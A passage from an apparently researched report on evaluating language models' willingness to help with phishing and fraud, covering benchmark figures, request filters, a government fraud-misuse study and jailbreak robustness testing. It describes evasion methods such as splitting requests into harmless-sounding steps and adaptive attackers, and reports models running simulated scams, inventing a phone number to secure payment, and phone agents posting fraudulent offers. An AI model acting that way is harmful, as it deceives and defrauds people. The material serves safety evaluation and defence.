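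Mishra and colleagues measured the response rate, which is the share of requests that drew any substantive answer, and the attack success rate, which counts only answers that a fraudster could use directly. A model might respond to a request for a fake bank page with general remarks about web design, which would raise its response rate but not its attack success rate. Each cell in the table lists the response rate first, then the attack success rate.

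| Model | Web pages | Emails | Text messages | Phone scripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% / 2.5% | 4% / 4% | 33.5% / 33.5% | 19.5% / 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 53.5% / 13% | 60% / 26.5% | 48.5% / 37% | 52% / 36% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% / 35% | 48% / 45.5% | 49% / 48% | 75.5% / 75% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.5% / 53% | 62% / 59.5% | 49.5% / 48.5% | 48.5% / 48.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 89% / 68.5% | 86% / 85.5% | 44.5% / 44.5% | 78.5% / 77.5% |
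| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.5% / 64.5% | 79.5% / 79.5% | 63.5% / 61.5% | 92% / 87.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 99.5% / 82% | 98.5% / 89% | 84% / 82% | 94% / 91.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 96% / 84% | 99% / 97.5% | 98% / 98% | 99% / 98.5% |

The paper defines the attack success rate as a share of the answers, but the figures only make sense as shares of all 200 requests in each column. Llama 3.1 answered ten of the web requests (5%) and had an attack success rate of 2.5%. That rate would amount to a quarter of one answer if it were a share of the ten answers, whereas 2.5% of all 200 requests is five usable pages.

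Most models wrote emails, text messages and phone scripts that were nearly all usable. Usable web pages were harder to produce. DeepSeek-R1 8B answered 107 of the 200 web requests but produced only 26 usable pages. Poor work therefore explains much of its low attack success rate, and an equally willing but more skilled model would be more dangerous.

Across the eight models Mishra and colleagues tested, the average attack success rate was 50% for web pages, 57% for text messages, 61% for emails and 67% for phone scripts. This contradicts their statement that text messages consistently had the lowest rates. Llama 3.1 was most vulnerable to requests for text messages. It wrote usable emails for only 4% of requests but usable text messages for 33.5%, so testing only email would have made it look far safer than it was.

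The paper doesn't explain who or what decided whether an answer was usable. This matters most for web pages, because a page can look finished but not work. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write copies of the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo, then ran the code. Of the outputs that got past the models' safeguards, 96.2% displayed properly, but only 38.7% of the displayed pages captured what a victim typed and stored it for the attacker. The most common problem was that the page silently failed to save the data. Real phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals use, worked 57.8% of the time in the same test.

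The models' skill mattered more than whether they had guardrails. GPT-4.1, a commercial model, produced working pages 86% to 94% of the time, while "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models without the usual restrictions, rarely exceeded 45%. A criminal who wants a working page may therefore do better by tricking a strong commercial model than by using a weak one that never refuses. If Mishra and colleagues judged web pages by reading them, their figures for those pages are probably too high, because a page can read well even if its code doesn't work. Emails and text messages don't have this problem because they don't depend on hidden code.

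GuardPhish was published in April 2026, but the eight models it tested all date from early 2025 or before, and none has more than 27 billion parameters. The results show how unreliable refusal training was in small models that people can still download, but they are weak evidence about the best current open-weight models.

### Recognising phishing and writing it anyway

Mishra and colleagues had already used five of the eight models (those from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families) to sort the whole collection. They showed each model a request and told it to answer 1 for phishing or 0 for legitimate use. The models missed between 0.8% and 4% of the phishing requests, yet most of them often complied when asked to carry out such requests. Phi-3 missed fewer than 1% of the phishing requests when sorting but wrote usable material for 82% to 91.5% of them, depending on the channel.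 Mishra and colleagues call this difference the enforcement gap.

The difference between the two tasks helps explain the gap. In the sorting task, the model received instructions describing what phishing looks like and had to give a verdict. In the writing task, it received only the request and followed it, as it had mostly learned to do. A model can contain the information needed to recognise a scam without having been trained to use it before answering.

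The sorting instructions also made the models seem better at detecting phishing than they were, because each model had to label a request as phishing whenever its purpose was uncertain. Phi-3 labelled 21% of the legitimate requests as phishing, and Llama 3.1 labelled 26%. Many of these mistakes involved requests about how to recognise scams. A model that labelled every request as phishing would miss none, so a low miss rate has to be considered together with the false alarms.

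The gap varied between models. Llama 3.1 also missed fewer than 1% of phishing requests, and it wrote usable emails for only 4%. Mishra and colleagues suspect that it is cautious in general rather than specifically trained against phishing. They could have tested this by asking it to write the legitimate emails in their collection, but they report writing results only for phishing requests.

Developers therefore can't use a quiz on identifying scams in place of a test that asks the model to write one. The results also suggest defending against misuse by checking each request before the model answers it.

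### A filter in front of the model

Mishra and colleagues built such a check by training five small language models to sort requests into phishing and legitimate. The best, based on DistilBERT, correctly classified 98.27% of the requests held back from training. It is small enough to run on modest hardware, and an organisation could place it in front of any open-weight model without changing that model.

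That accuracy may not carry over to requests from real users, because the held-back requests came from the same collection as the training data. Mishra and colleagues generated the phishing requests for web pages, emails and text messages with GPT-4o mini, but all the legitimate requests with Grok. The filter could therefore have scored well in those three channels partly by distinguishing the two models' writing styles. Mishra and colleagues also removed only exact duplicates, although many requests were variations on a template, with a verb replaced or a clause moved. The training data may have included near-copies of the held-back requests as a result.

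Even if the accuracy held up, false alarms would be a problem wherever phishing is rare. A company's staff might send 10,000 requests a day to an internal model, ten of them for phishing. A filter that was wrong 1.73% of the time on both kinds of request would usually catch all ten, but it would also block about 170 legitimate requests. The company could have the filter flag requests for review instead, but someone would have to read about 180 of them a day to find the ten for phishing.

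The filter protects only systems whose operators install it, and a criminal who downloads a model will leave the filter out. It could help a bank or university that hosts its own copy of the model and worries about misuse by staff or students.

### Whether shared benchmarks score fraud separately

These researchers each chose their own requests and scoring rules, so their results can't be compared directly. A shared benchmark gives every model the same test. One of the best known is AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The official test has 12,000 single requests, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and MLCommons keeps them confidential so that developers can't train their models to pass.

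AILuminate doesn't grade fraud separately. It puts fraud and scams in a hazard called nonviolent crimes, together with theft, arson, drug offences, labour trafficking, illegal gun-making and hacking. Each model receives an overall grade and one for each hazard. The grades mostly compare a model's share of bad answers with a reference system's share. The reference system is based on two of the safest small open-weight models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Very Good" means half or less.

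A weakness in fraud could go unnoticed in such a grade, as it could in Anthropic's average over 16 areas. If 100 of the 1,000 requests about nonviolent crimes concerned fraud, a model that failed 30 of those and passed all the others would have an overall failure rate of 3%. It would still be graded "Good" if the reference system also failed 3%.

A good general safety grade may not reflect a model's phishing risk. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Google's Gemma 2 9B with an overall AILuminate grade of "Very Good". In the GuardPhish test, the larger Gemma 2 27B produced usable phishing material for 35% to 75% of requests, depending on the channel. These results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size and the tests differ in content and scoring. But a company that chose a Gemma model based on the AILuminate grade would have had no warning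 about phishing.

AILuminate's rules are also more lenient in places than Heiding and Lermen's. Graders should assume good intentions when a case is truly ambiguous, and characters in a story may say things that the model should not say directly. A scam email written for a novel might therefore pass, while Heiding and Lermen's grader would fail it. But AILuminate's automated graders err towards marking safe answers as unsafe, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that the uncertainty can span more than one grade.

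MLCommons has also released a draft jailbreak benchmark, but it uses the same 12 hazards and so doesn't grade fraud separately either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under normal use and that every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts.

Some newer benchmarks separate fraud from other crimes. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), which covers financial settings, has a category for fraud, and *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark built around American and South Korean law, lists fraud and scams under separate headings. *HarmProfile* (2026) divides fraud into subcategories. One covers phishing and social engineering, defined as content that deceives people into revealing credentials or taking unsafe actions, and others cover financial scams and forged documents. If developers reported results at that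 level of detail, buyers could compare models on phishing directly.

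## A government test of help with whole frauds

Writing the message is only one step in most frauds. Someone who poses as a company's chief executive must also find out who pays the invoices, answer that person's questions and avoid detection. The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* summarises a February 2026 study of how much language models help with the whole process. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that the models gave only limited practical help. This is far more reassuring than the results from single requests, largely because of how the institute built and scored its test.

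### Twelve prompts for each fraud

The institute chose three frauds. In a romance scam, the offender feigns affection online and then asks for money. In CEO impersonation, an employee gets a payment order that seems to come from the boss. In identity theft, the offender obtains and uses someone's personal details. The institute's version of identity theft relied more on technical methods than the other two frauds.

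The test paired each fraud with three types of offender: an individual without technical skills, an individual with them, and an organised group. The prompts followed the crime through six stages: planning, gathering intelligence, preparing false material, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. Each stage had two prompts, so each combination of fraud and offender had twelve, and the test had 108 in total.

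The institute wrote these prompts in two versions, one openly malicious and the other splitting the fraud into requests that sounded harmless, a technique known as decomposition. Requests in the study included one for "realistic backstories for dating profiles", which a novelist could have sent, and one for programming tools that gather intelligence without leaving obvious traces, which a security tester could have sent.

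In workshops, police and policy specialists checked that the frauds were realistic priorities and that the follow-up prompts resembled what an offender would ask next. The test based its definition of fraud on the UK's Fraud Act 2006, under which a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a statement they know may be untrue, intending to gain by it or cause someone a loss. This definition should remain usable as criminals' methods change, because it depends on conduct and intent rather than on technology.

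Fourteen models answered the prompts: five Claude models, two from OpenAI, two Grok models from xAI, three from Mistral, and two "uncensored" models, which other people had retrained to remove their refusals. The institute ran some models at several reasoning settings and also tried basic jailbreaks, which brought the total to 20,088 answers, or 93 for each of the 216 prompts. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the results offer little direct evidence about the models on sale at the end of 2026.

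### Two scales instead of a yes or no

The institute scored every answer from one to six on two scales, whereas most single-request tests record only whether a model complied. Actionability measures whether an offender could use the answer directly in a fraud. Information access measures whether the answer gathers or combines relevant information better than a basic web search would.

On both scales, a score of one is effectively a refusal, and a two means general information about as good as a basic search would find. A three goes somewhat further. From four upwards, the answer looks ready to use or shows signs of specialised insight, and scores of five and six mean stronger help still.

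The two scores can differ widely for the same answer. A fake bank alert that needs only a link added is highly actionable, but it contains nothing a fraudster couldn't get from an old scam email. A detailed account of how banks check unusual payments could be the reverse, because the fraudster would learn a lot but still have to turn it into a plan.

A grader model scored the answers, and the institute compared a sample of those scores with experts' scores. The agreement coefficients for the two scales were 0.721 and 0.787, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers considered the grader more reliable on actionability than on information access, where the right score depends on what an offender could easily find elsewhere.

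### Mostly low scores

The models' answers were more often informative than directly useful. On actionability, 88.5% of the answers scored one or two, about 6% scored three, and 5.6% scored four or more. On information access, 67.5% scored one or two, a quarter scored three, and 7.5% scored four or more.

High scores were so rare that even a small error rate in the grader would matter. If it wrongly gave a four to 2% of the answers that deserved less, those mistakes would make up about a third of all the high actionability scores. The institute acknowledges that some high scores may be errors. The grader could also have missed some useful answers, which would make the count of high scores too low.

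The percentages are shares of answers, not of whole frauds, and an offender who works through twelve prompts has twelve chances to get something useful. If every answer independently had a 5.6% chance of scoring four or more, about half of all twelve-prompt conversations would contain at least one such answer. The true share is probably lower, because high scores were much more common with some models than with others. Still, one good answer may be enough for an offender if it is the letter asking for payment.

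### Models stripped of safety training

The two uncensored models scored four or more on actionability in 22.5% of their answers, about four times the overall rate. The institute also used a statistical model to estimate each model's average score with the other conditions held equal. With harmless-sounding prompts, estimated actionability ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B.

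Traces of the original safety training remained. One uncensored model supplied the requested dating-profile backstories, then advised the user to be "authentic and honest" and not to invent a persona. The answer still scored four on actionability.

The UK AI Security Institute reported that the highest scores were "almost entirely concentrated" in open-weight models with weakened or removed guardrails, but in the study's own figures, about three quarters of the high actionability scores came from models that still had their makers' safety training. The two uncensored models produced the other quarter. Their share was that low because the institute ran several of the other models at more than one setting and so collected more answers from them. Even if the two had given an equal share of the answers, two in every fourteen, and scored high on 22.5% of them, they would have produced less than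 60% of the high scores.

With harmless-sounding prompts, Mistral Medium, a commercial model, had the highest estimated score for information access at 3.11, ahead of the uncensored Llama at 2.85.

The institute concludes that the risk depends on safety training rather than capability, since larger and newer models didn't score higher. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the web scored slightly lower than the ordinary version, though it may also have had extra safeguards. But the study couldn't fully separate models' willingness to help from their ability, because the uncensored models were small, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, and the institute had no leading model without refusals for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low because it withheld help it could have given.

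The 22.5% figure may understate what an offender could get by removing the refusals from a leading model, which might well be more useful to a fraudster than either of the uncensored ones. Ji and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was better at building working login pages than the uncensored models they tested.

### Stating the purpose and hiding it

Every model gave more help when the prompts sounded harmless. On average, these prompts raised the estimated score for actionability by 0.86 points (0.41 to 1.24 across models) and for information access by 1.20 points (0.70 to 1.34). Claude Sonnet 4, for example, rose from 1.25 to 2.03 on actionability, or from nearly always refusing to giving about as much help as a basic search.

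The table compares this effect with those of the other factors. Each figure is the gap between the most and least helpful options, in the units of the institute's regression.

| Factor | Actionability | Information access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 4.82 | 2.98 |
| Malicious or harmless-sounding prompts | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | 1.01 |
| Type of offender | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Basic jailbreak | 0.03 | 0.04 |

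The gaps are in log-odds, so a gap of 2.86 multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 17, while a gap of 0.03 multiplies them by only 1.03. An offender therefore got much more help by choosing a different model or hiding the purpose, but almost no more by using the jailbreaks. The type of offender made little difference, so an unskilled individual got roughly the same help as an organised group.

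In the six models that could reason before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more help. This may only mean that a refusal takes less reasoning than a useful answer. The reasoning also led to different conclusions in different runs. In one, a model refused the request about gathering intelligence because the way the conversation had progressed suggested a malicious purpose. In another, it answered the same prompt with technical details and a note that they could be misused.

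### Why social manipulation got through more often

When the prompts were openly malicious, the models refused almost all identity theft requests, and their average actionability score was 1.17. Romance scams averaged 1.46 and CEO impersonation 1.62. With harmless-sounding prompts, the identity theft score rose to 1.89, and the institute reports smaller increases for the other two frauds. These scores are hard to reconcile with the overall increase of 0.86, which is larger than the increase for any of the three frauds, so the order of the frauds is probably more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

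The institute suggests that legitimate and harmful requests are harder to tell apart when they involve social manipulation. A request for a way into someone else's account is already suspicious, and a stated criminal purpose makes it more so. Presenting the request as security research gives the model a seemingly legitimate reason to answer, which would explain the large increase. A request for a message that wins a stranger's trust looks like ordinary business writing, and a model may treat it that way even when the user admits a bad purpose.

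Phishing depends mainly on social manipulation. Of the three frauds, CEO impersonation is the closest to spear phishing, and it scored highest when the purpose was stated. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that firmly refuses to help with hacking will also refuse to write a scam letter.

The differences between the frauds are modest, and even 1.62 is below the level of a basic search. But a model with a low average may still occasionally give serious help. A model would average 1.62 if it gave search-level information for 62% of prompts and refused the rest, but also if it refused 79% and wrote something ready to use for the other 21%, which would be much more valuable to a fraudster.

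Harm that looks like ordinary activity is also a problem when models act instead of giving advice. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a real phone, using 27 commercial apps, plainly worded requests and no jailbreaks. Simple defences curbed obvious abuses but largely failed against schemes such as coordinated fake reviews, in which each step looks like normal use of an app. In a ticket scam, an agent running GPT-5.4 posted fraudulent offers under posts about a concert, then read a victim's profile and posting history and sent them a tailored message.

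The agents completed an average of 68.8% of the misuse tasks on real phones. The tasks covered six categories, including fraud, harassment and false information, so the figure doesn't measure fraud alone. Sun and colleagues also found that agents often classified a request as harmful when asked to judge it, but carried it out when given it as a task. Mishra and colleagues had found the same gap in models that only wrote text.

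### Fixed prompts and no measured baseline

The institute wrote its prompts in advance, which let it give every model the same ones. But a fixed list can't reproduce the persistence that worked for the Reuters reporters, so the study's scores probably understate what a determined user could get.

The jailbreaks were also low-effort. Their negligible effect suggests that the tested models had learned to resist crude attempts to switch off their safety rules, but it doesn't show how the models would have done against an expert who spent a week on the problem.

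The study covered only text, though many romance scams depend on photographs, and a criminal may use a cloned voice to make a false payment order more convincing. It also covered only three frauds. It had no separate scenario for forged documents, for example, which account for 30% of false applications for bank accounts in the UK, according to figures the researchers cite.

The information access scale compares each answer with what an offender could have found by searching the web, which experts estimated rather than the institute measuring it. Their estimates could be wrong in either direction. A fraud investigator knows which terms to search for and may consider something easy to find that would take a beginner days, but may also overlook a forum where criminals share the same advice freely. To measure what people find, researchers could give 50 people a search engine and another 50 a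 model, set both groups the same planning exercise, and have police officers mark the results without knowing who had used which. The institute's researchers recommend comparisons with human performance in future studies.

Neither scale measures how much work the model saves. Hazell's Wikipedia-based emails might have scored only two on information access, although Hazell's concern was how cheap they were. The institute did ask the models how to scale up a fraud, but giving good advice on that is different from writing and sending all the messages.

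### Why single-request tests look more alarming

Four of the six models in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* did badly, while the institute found that only 5.6% of answers were close to usable. Both findings can be right, because the studies scored different things, used different requests and tested mostly different models.

A message that Heiding and Lermen counted as a failure could score high on the institute's actionability scale but low on information access, because scam emails are easy to find. A model could therefore fail all of their requests and still give an offender little new information.

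The requests account for more of the difference. Heiding and Lermen asked only for messages, while the institute asked for help across six stages, only some of which involve writing to a victim. Suppose a model wrote a perfect scam email for one of the twelve prompts and gave only search-level information for the other eleven. Nearly 92% of its answers would score two or less on actionability, slightly better than the 88.5% in the study. But it would comply with every request in a test that asked only for phishing emails.

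The two studies also had only two models in common, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The institute didn't test Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek or Llama 4 Maverick, three of the four models that did badly in Heiding and Lermen's test. Five of the institute's fourteen models were Claude models, and it ran four of those at several reasoning settings, so Anthropic's relatively cautious models probably strongly influenced the overall percentages. A sample with more models from Google, DeepSeek and Meta might have produced higher scores.

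The institute's results are more reassuring about fraudsters who lack knowledge than about those who lack labour. Someone who has never run a scam would have learned little from most of the answers. But a model that writes fluent messages on request can do work for someone who already knows how to run one but writes poor English or can talk to only a few victims a day.

### A model that runs the scam itself

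Squire draws a similar distinction between help given to a human scammer, which the institute measured, and a model's willingness to carry out the scam. In November 2026, Squire tested that willingness in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Grok 4.7. Each played a seller on Facebook Marketplace who offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four levels of caution.

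The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%, usually by the seller's third turn. Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment. As the seller, Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, collected the fee in 99. When the most cautious buyer wanted proof that a real person was selling the furniture, Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all of them.

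The 61% doesn't show how many people would fall for the scam, because the buyers were told to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. A payment also doesn't always show that the seller model was willing to commit fraud, because its instructions never said that the furniture didn't exist. The model was told to discourage collection in person and get the money first, which is suspicious, but a legitimate seller who was in a hurry and could deliver might want the same. In 472 conversations, though, the model recognised the arrangement as a possible scam, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway. In one of those 133, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that it did intend to deliver, although it had no furniture and no means of delivering it.

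Squire also found that refusals were a poor measure of whether the buyer was safe. The Claude and GPT models rarely refused to play the seller. But when the most cautious buyer objected to sending money to a stranger, each model agreed to accept payment on delivery in at least 26 of 30 conversations. A test that counted refusals would have recorded nearly all of these conversations as failures, even though the buyer had lost nothing.

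## Tests against persistent attackers

Most of the tests described so far count how often a model refuses requests that the tester wrote in advance. A fraudster who gets a refusal can change the request and send it again. A refusal rate on fixed requests therefore doesn't measure robustness, which is how well a model's guardrails hold when someone keeps trying to get past them.

Attackers that adapt can succeed far more often than those that use fixed prompts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests on many subjects. Disguising each request in six preset ways produced 80 successes in 46,956 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, so at most about 1% of the requests got through. An attacker that could read the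 model's answers and revise its approach got harmful help with 8.5% of the same requests.

### Fixed sets of known jailbreaks

The easiest robustness test to run uses a stored collection of jailbreaks, which the developer tries against each new model. OpenAI's collection for GPT-6 Astra covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, but not fraud. Attacker models wrote the prompts, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

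A fixed set of prompts is useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned, but it is a poor guide to what a new attacker would achieve, because a model can learn to refuse familiar attacks without becoming much harder to fool. OpenAI guards against this by taking half of its prompts from an attacker that it did not use to produce training data. If Astra had learned to refuse only the kinds of attacks it was trained on, it should do worse on that half. The attackers still targeted Astra's predecessors, though, so the 32-point gap probably overstates the improvement.

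A fixed set for phishing would also go out of date quickly, as the Reuters requests did for Gemini once Google had retrained it.

### Attackers that react to the answers

OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers that read the model's replies and change their strategy over several turns. The score depends on the number of attempts the attacker gets. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt, so one failure in 50 counts the same as 50 failures. This suits phishing because a usable email is just as useful to a fraudster after 49 refusals as it would be on the first attempt.

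Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on this test, and OpenAI considers that promising because the attackers were quite different from those used in training. OpenAI doesn't mention fraud in its account of the test. It ran both jailbreak tests without the production filters, as it did its main safety tests.

Franco's experiment does include fraud. The attacker was an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refused anything. In one version of the attack, it reworded each request once, without seeing a reply. In the adaptive version, it had up to three rounds to learn from the replies. Five grader models from different companies then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four rated harmful.

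| Attack and subject | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rewording, all subjects | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive, all subjects | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One rewording, criminal and economic | 4.9% | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| Adaptive, criminal and economic | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |

The "criminal and economic" category covers fraud and scams, white-collar crime, other illegal activity and evading the law. Against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, a single rewording worked more often in this category than the adaptive attack. White-collar crime accounts for part of that. Fable 5.1 failed on 31.7% of white-collar crime attempts across the two attacks, so its average failure rate for the rest of the category must be lower than the table suggests.

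Franco put phishing in a separate cybersecurity subcategory with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The order of the models reversed there. Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts, Fable 5 on three attempts in all, and Fable 5.1 on none. The results for crime and economics suggest that Fable 5.1 was not secure, which a reader who looked only at the phishing label would miss.

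Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, which are meant to block phishing that delivers malware but not fraud or scams that don't involve malware. The filters could explain why the Fable models did so well on phishing and ransomware and worse on other crime. But Franco did not set out to test production filters, so the models' training may be responsible instead.

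The attacks' success rates depend heavily on how many graders must agree that an answer is a failure. Over the two attacks combined, the rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.39% when one grader was enough, 5.76% when four had to agree, and 1.37% when all five did. Fable 5.1 failed more often than Opus 4.8 under the stricter rules but slightly less often under the two most lenient ones. Reading only the start of an answer would also cause errors. In a sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed failures that Franco read, about a fifth opened like a refusal or a lesson and then supplied the forbidden material. One opened with a remark that the request seemed to be cut off, then gave a complete seven-step plan for manipulating someone.

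Franco also found that Fable 5 answered only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the adaptive attack worked about equally often on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent strength comes from declining to engage. That is true, but declining to answer still stops a fraudster, and the attempts that Fable 5 answered may not be the same ones that Opus 4.8 did. The comparison is more useful as a warning that Fable 5 could lose its advantage if Anthropic made it less reluctant to reply.

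Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, so some of the increase could come from a better attacker. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain.

### Outside testers with a time budget

Anthropic hired three companies to attack Claude Opus 5 while its safeguards were switched on. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, using an approach tailored to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker with 150 attempts per task and also completed none.

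Anthropic runs a similar test. A helpful-only model plays the attacker and can call Opus 5 up to 400 times. The attacker is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic reports that the attacker's success rate is very low.

These are all cybersecurity tasks, such as encrypting a victim's files or stealing data in bulk. They are easier to score than phishing would be, because a program can check whether files are encrypted but not whether a letter about changed bank details is a fraud.

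Failing to find a jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 150 independent attempts at a task all fail, the true success rate could still be about 2%. And a criminal group might spend much longer than 16 hours on something valuable.

A short test may be enough for phishing. If a skilled tester needs 16 hours to get one scam email out of a model, a fraudster would do better to write the email without it. A guardrail that the tester can get past in five minutes is only a nuisance. A developer could give ten testers two hours each and a list of messages to obtain, such as a fake bank alert in Hindi or a chief executive's payment order, then report the median time to a usable one. That figure would be easier to relate to crime than a refusal rate, because fraudsters also consider how long a method takes.

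### What repeated attempts gain

Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.34% of forbidden requests and gave harmful help on the other 3.66%. How much these failures help a persistent fraudster depends on how they are distributed.

Suppose the model fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. It withstands all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 3.66%, this is about 53% after 20 attempts and almost 98% after 100.

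The same average could come from a model that always helps with 3.66% of the requests and never helps with the rest. A fraudster would then gain nothing by repeating a refused request, no matter how many times they sent it.

But a fraudster who wants card numbers can ask for a bank alert, then a parcel notice, then a message about a tax refund. If each request is in effect a new draw from the same pool, 20 requests again give a 53% chance of finding one that works. Refusing consistently protects a model much better when the attacker needs one particular thing, such as the recipe for a certain poison, than when many different outputs would do.

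Real models probably fall between the two extremes. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each request its own probability of success and use a beta distribution to describe how these probabilities vary. A beta distribution is a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. In their model, the share of requests that haven't worked after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means many requests have almost no chance of working, so extra attempts add little.

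The table shows the share of requests that would have worked at least once on three hypothetical models with the same first-attempt score. The middle column uses α = 0.1 and β = 2.63.

| Attempts at each request | All requests equally likely to work | Mixed | A fixed 3.66% always work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.66% | 3.66% | 3.66% |
| 20 | 53% | 21% | 3.66% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 46% | 3.66% |

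A test that sends each phishing request once can't distinguish a model that occasionally complies with most requests from one that always complies with the same few and refuses the rest. To tell them apart, the tester has to send each request many times in fresh sessions and record how often the model complies.

Testers can estimate the success rate over many attempts from a smaller number. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore be wrong for persistent attackers. The estimates of α and β apply only to the requests, attacker and grader used, so a developer would need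 to fit them again for phishing.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports data of this kind for four small open-weight models. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, at several randomness settings. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the grader gave more than one verdict. The rest behaved as in the fixed case. These percentages somewhat overstate how often a retry succeeds, because they count changes from refusal to partial help, and some changes came from the grader's inconsistency.

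The models were least consistent when the harm was debatable. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen classed 89% of copyright requests as unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests. Phishing requests that state no purpose are also debatable, so repeating them may succeed more often than repeating openly criminal ones.

Anthropic already has some of the necessary data. In the Claude Code test, Opus 5 was run ten times on each of 61 malicious requests and refused 89% of the time, so it failed to refuse in about 67 of the 610 runs. If every request had the same 11% chance of failing on each run, about 42 of the 61 would have failed at least once. If the same requests failed every time, only about seven would have. Anthropic publishes the pooled rate, which is compatible with both cases, but it could settle the question by also publishing how many requests failed at least once.

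It does publish both numbers for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded when the model reasoned first. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, at least one attempt would have succeeded in about nine of them. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario. In coding, almost the same share of attempts succeeded (0.56%), but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, so the rate per attempt doesn't show how widespread a weakness is. The same method would work for phishing, although these results don't apply to it.

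Franco's results also suggest that successes clustered in certain requests. If each of the attacker's three rounds had been equally likely to succeed, the first would have produced about a third of the apparent successes. It produced more than half, against both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The requests most likely to work succeeded early, and persisting with the others produced fewer successes.

These calculations assume that the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and a provider may close an account long before it has made a thousand scam requests. Twenty attempts spread over a few free accounts would be much harder to notice.

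### How severe a phishing jailbreak is

Jailbreaks differ in how much harm they make possible, so Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating them, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system. Anthropic's scale is for cybersecurity, but applying it to phishing shows why fraud is hard to rate on such scales.

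The rating is the sum of scores on four axes. Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many tasks the jailbreak works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the jailbreak.

A phishing jailbreak could score highly on the last two. Once the model has written an email, the attacker needs only a link and a list of addresses, whereas code that exploits a software flaw may need days of further work. Some pretexts that worked for the Reuters reporters were so simple that anyone might think of them.

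Breadth is harder to judge. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, because it is useful only against systems with that flaw. A jailbreak that produced only one kind of scam email would look equally narrow, yet a fraudster could send that email to 100,000 people. Variety would still help the fraudster, since mail filters can block identical messages.

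If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and the whole rating is zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that yields an ordinary fake bank alert rates zero, since the fraudster could have copied one from a spam folder.

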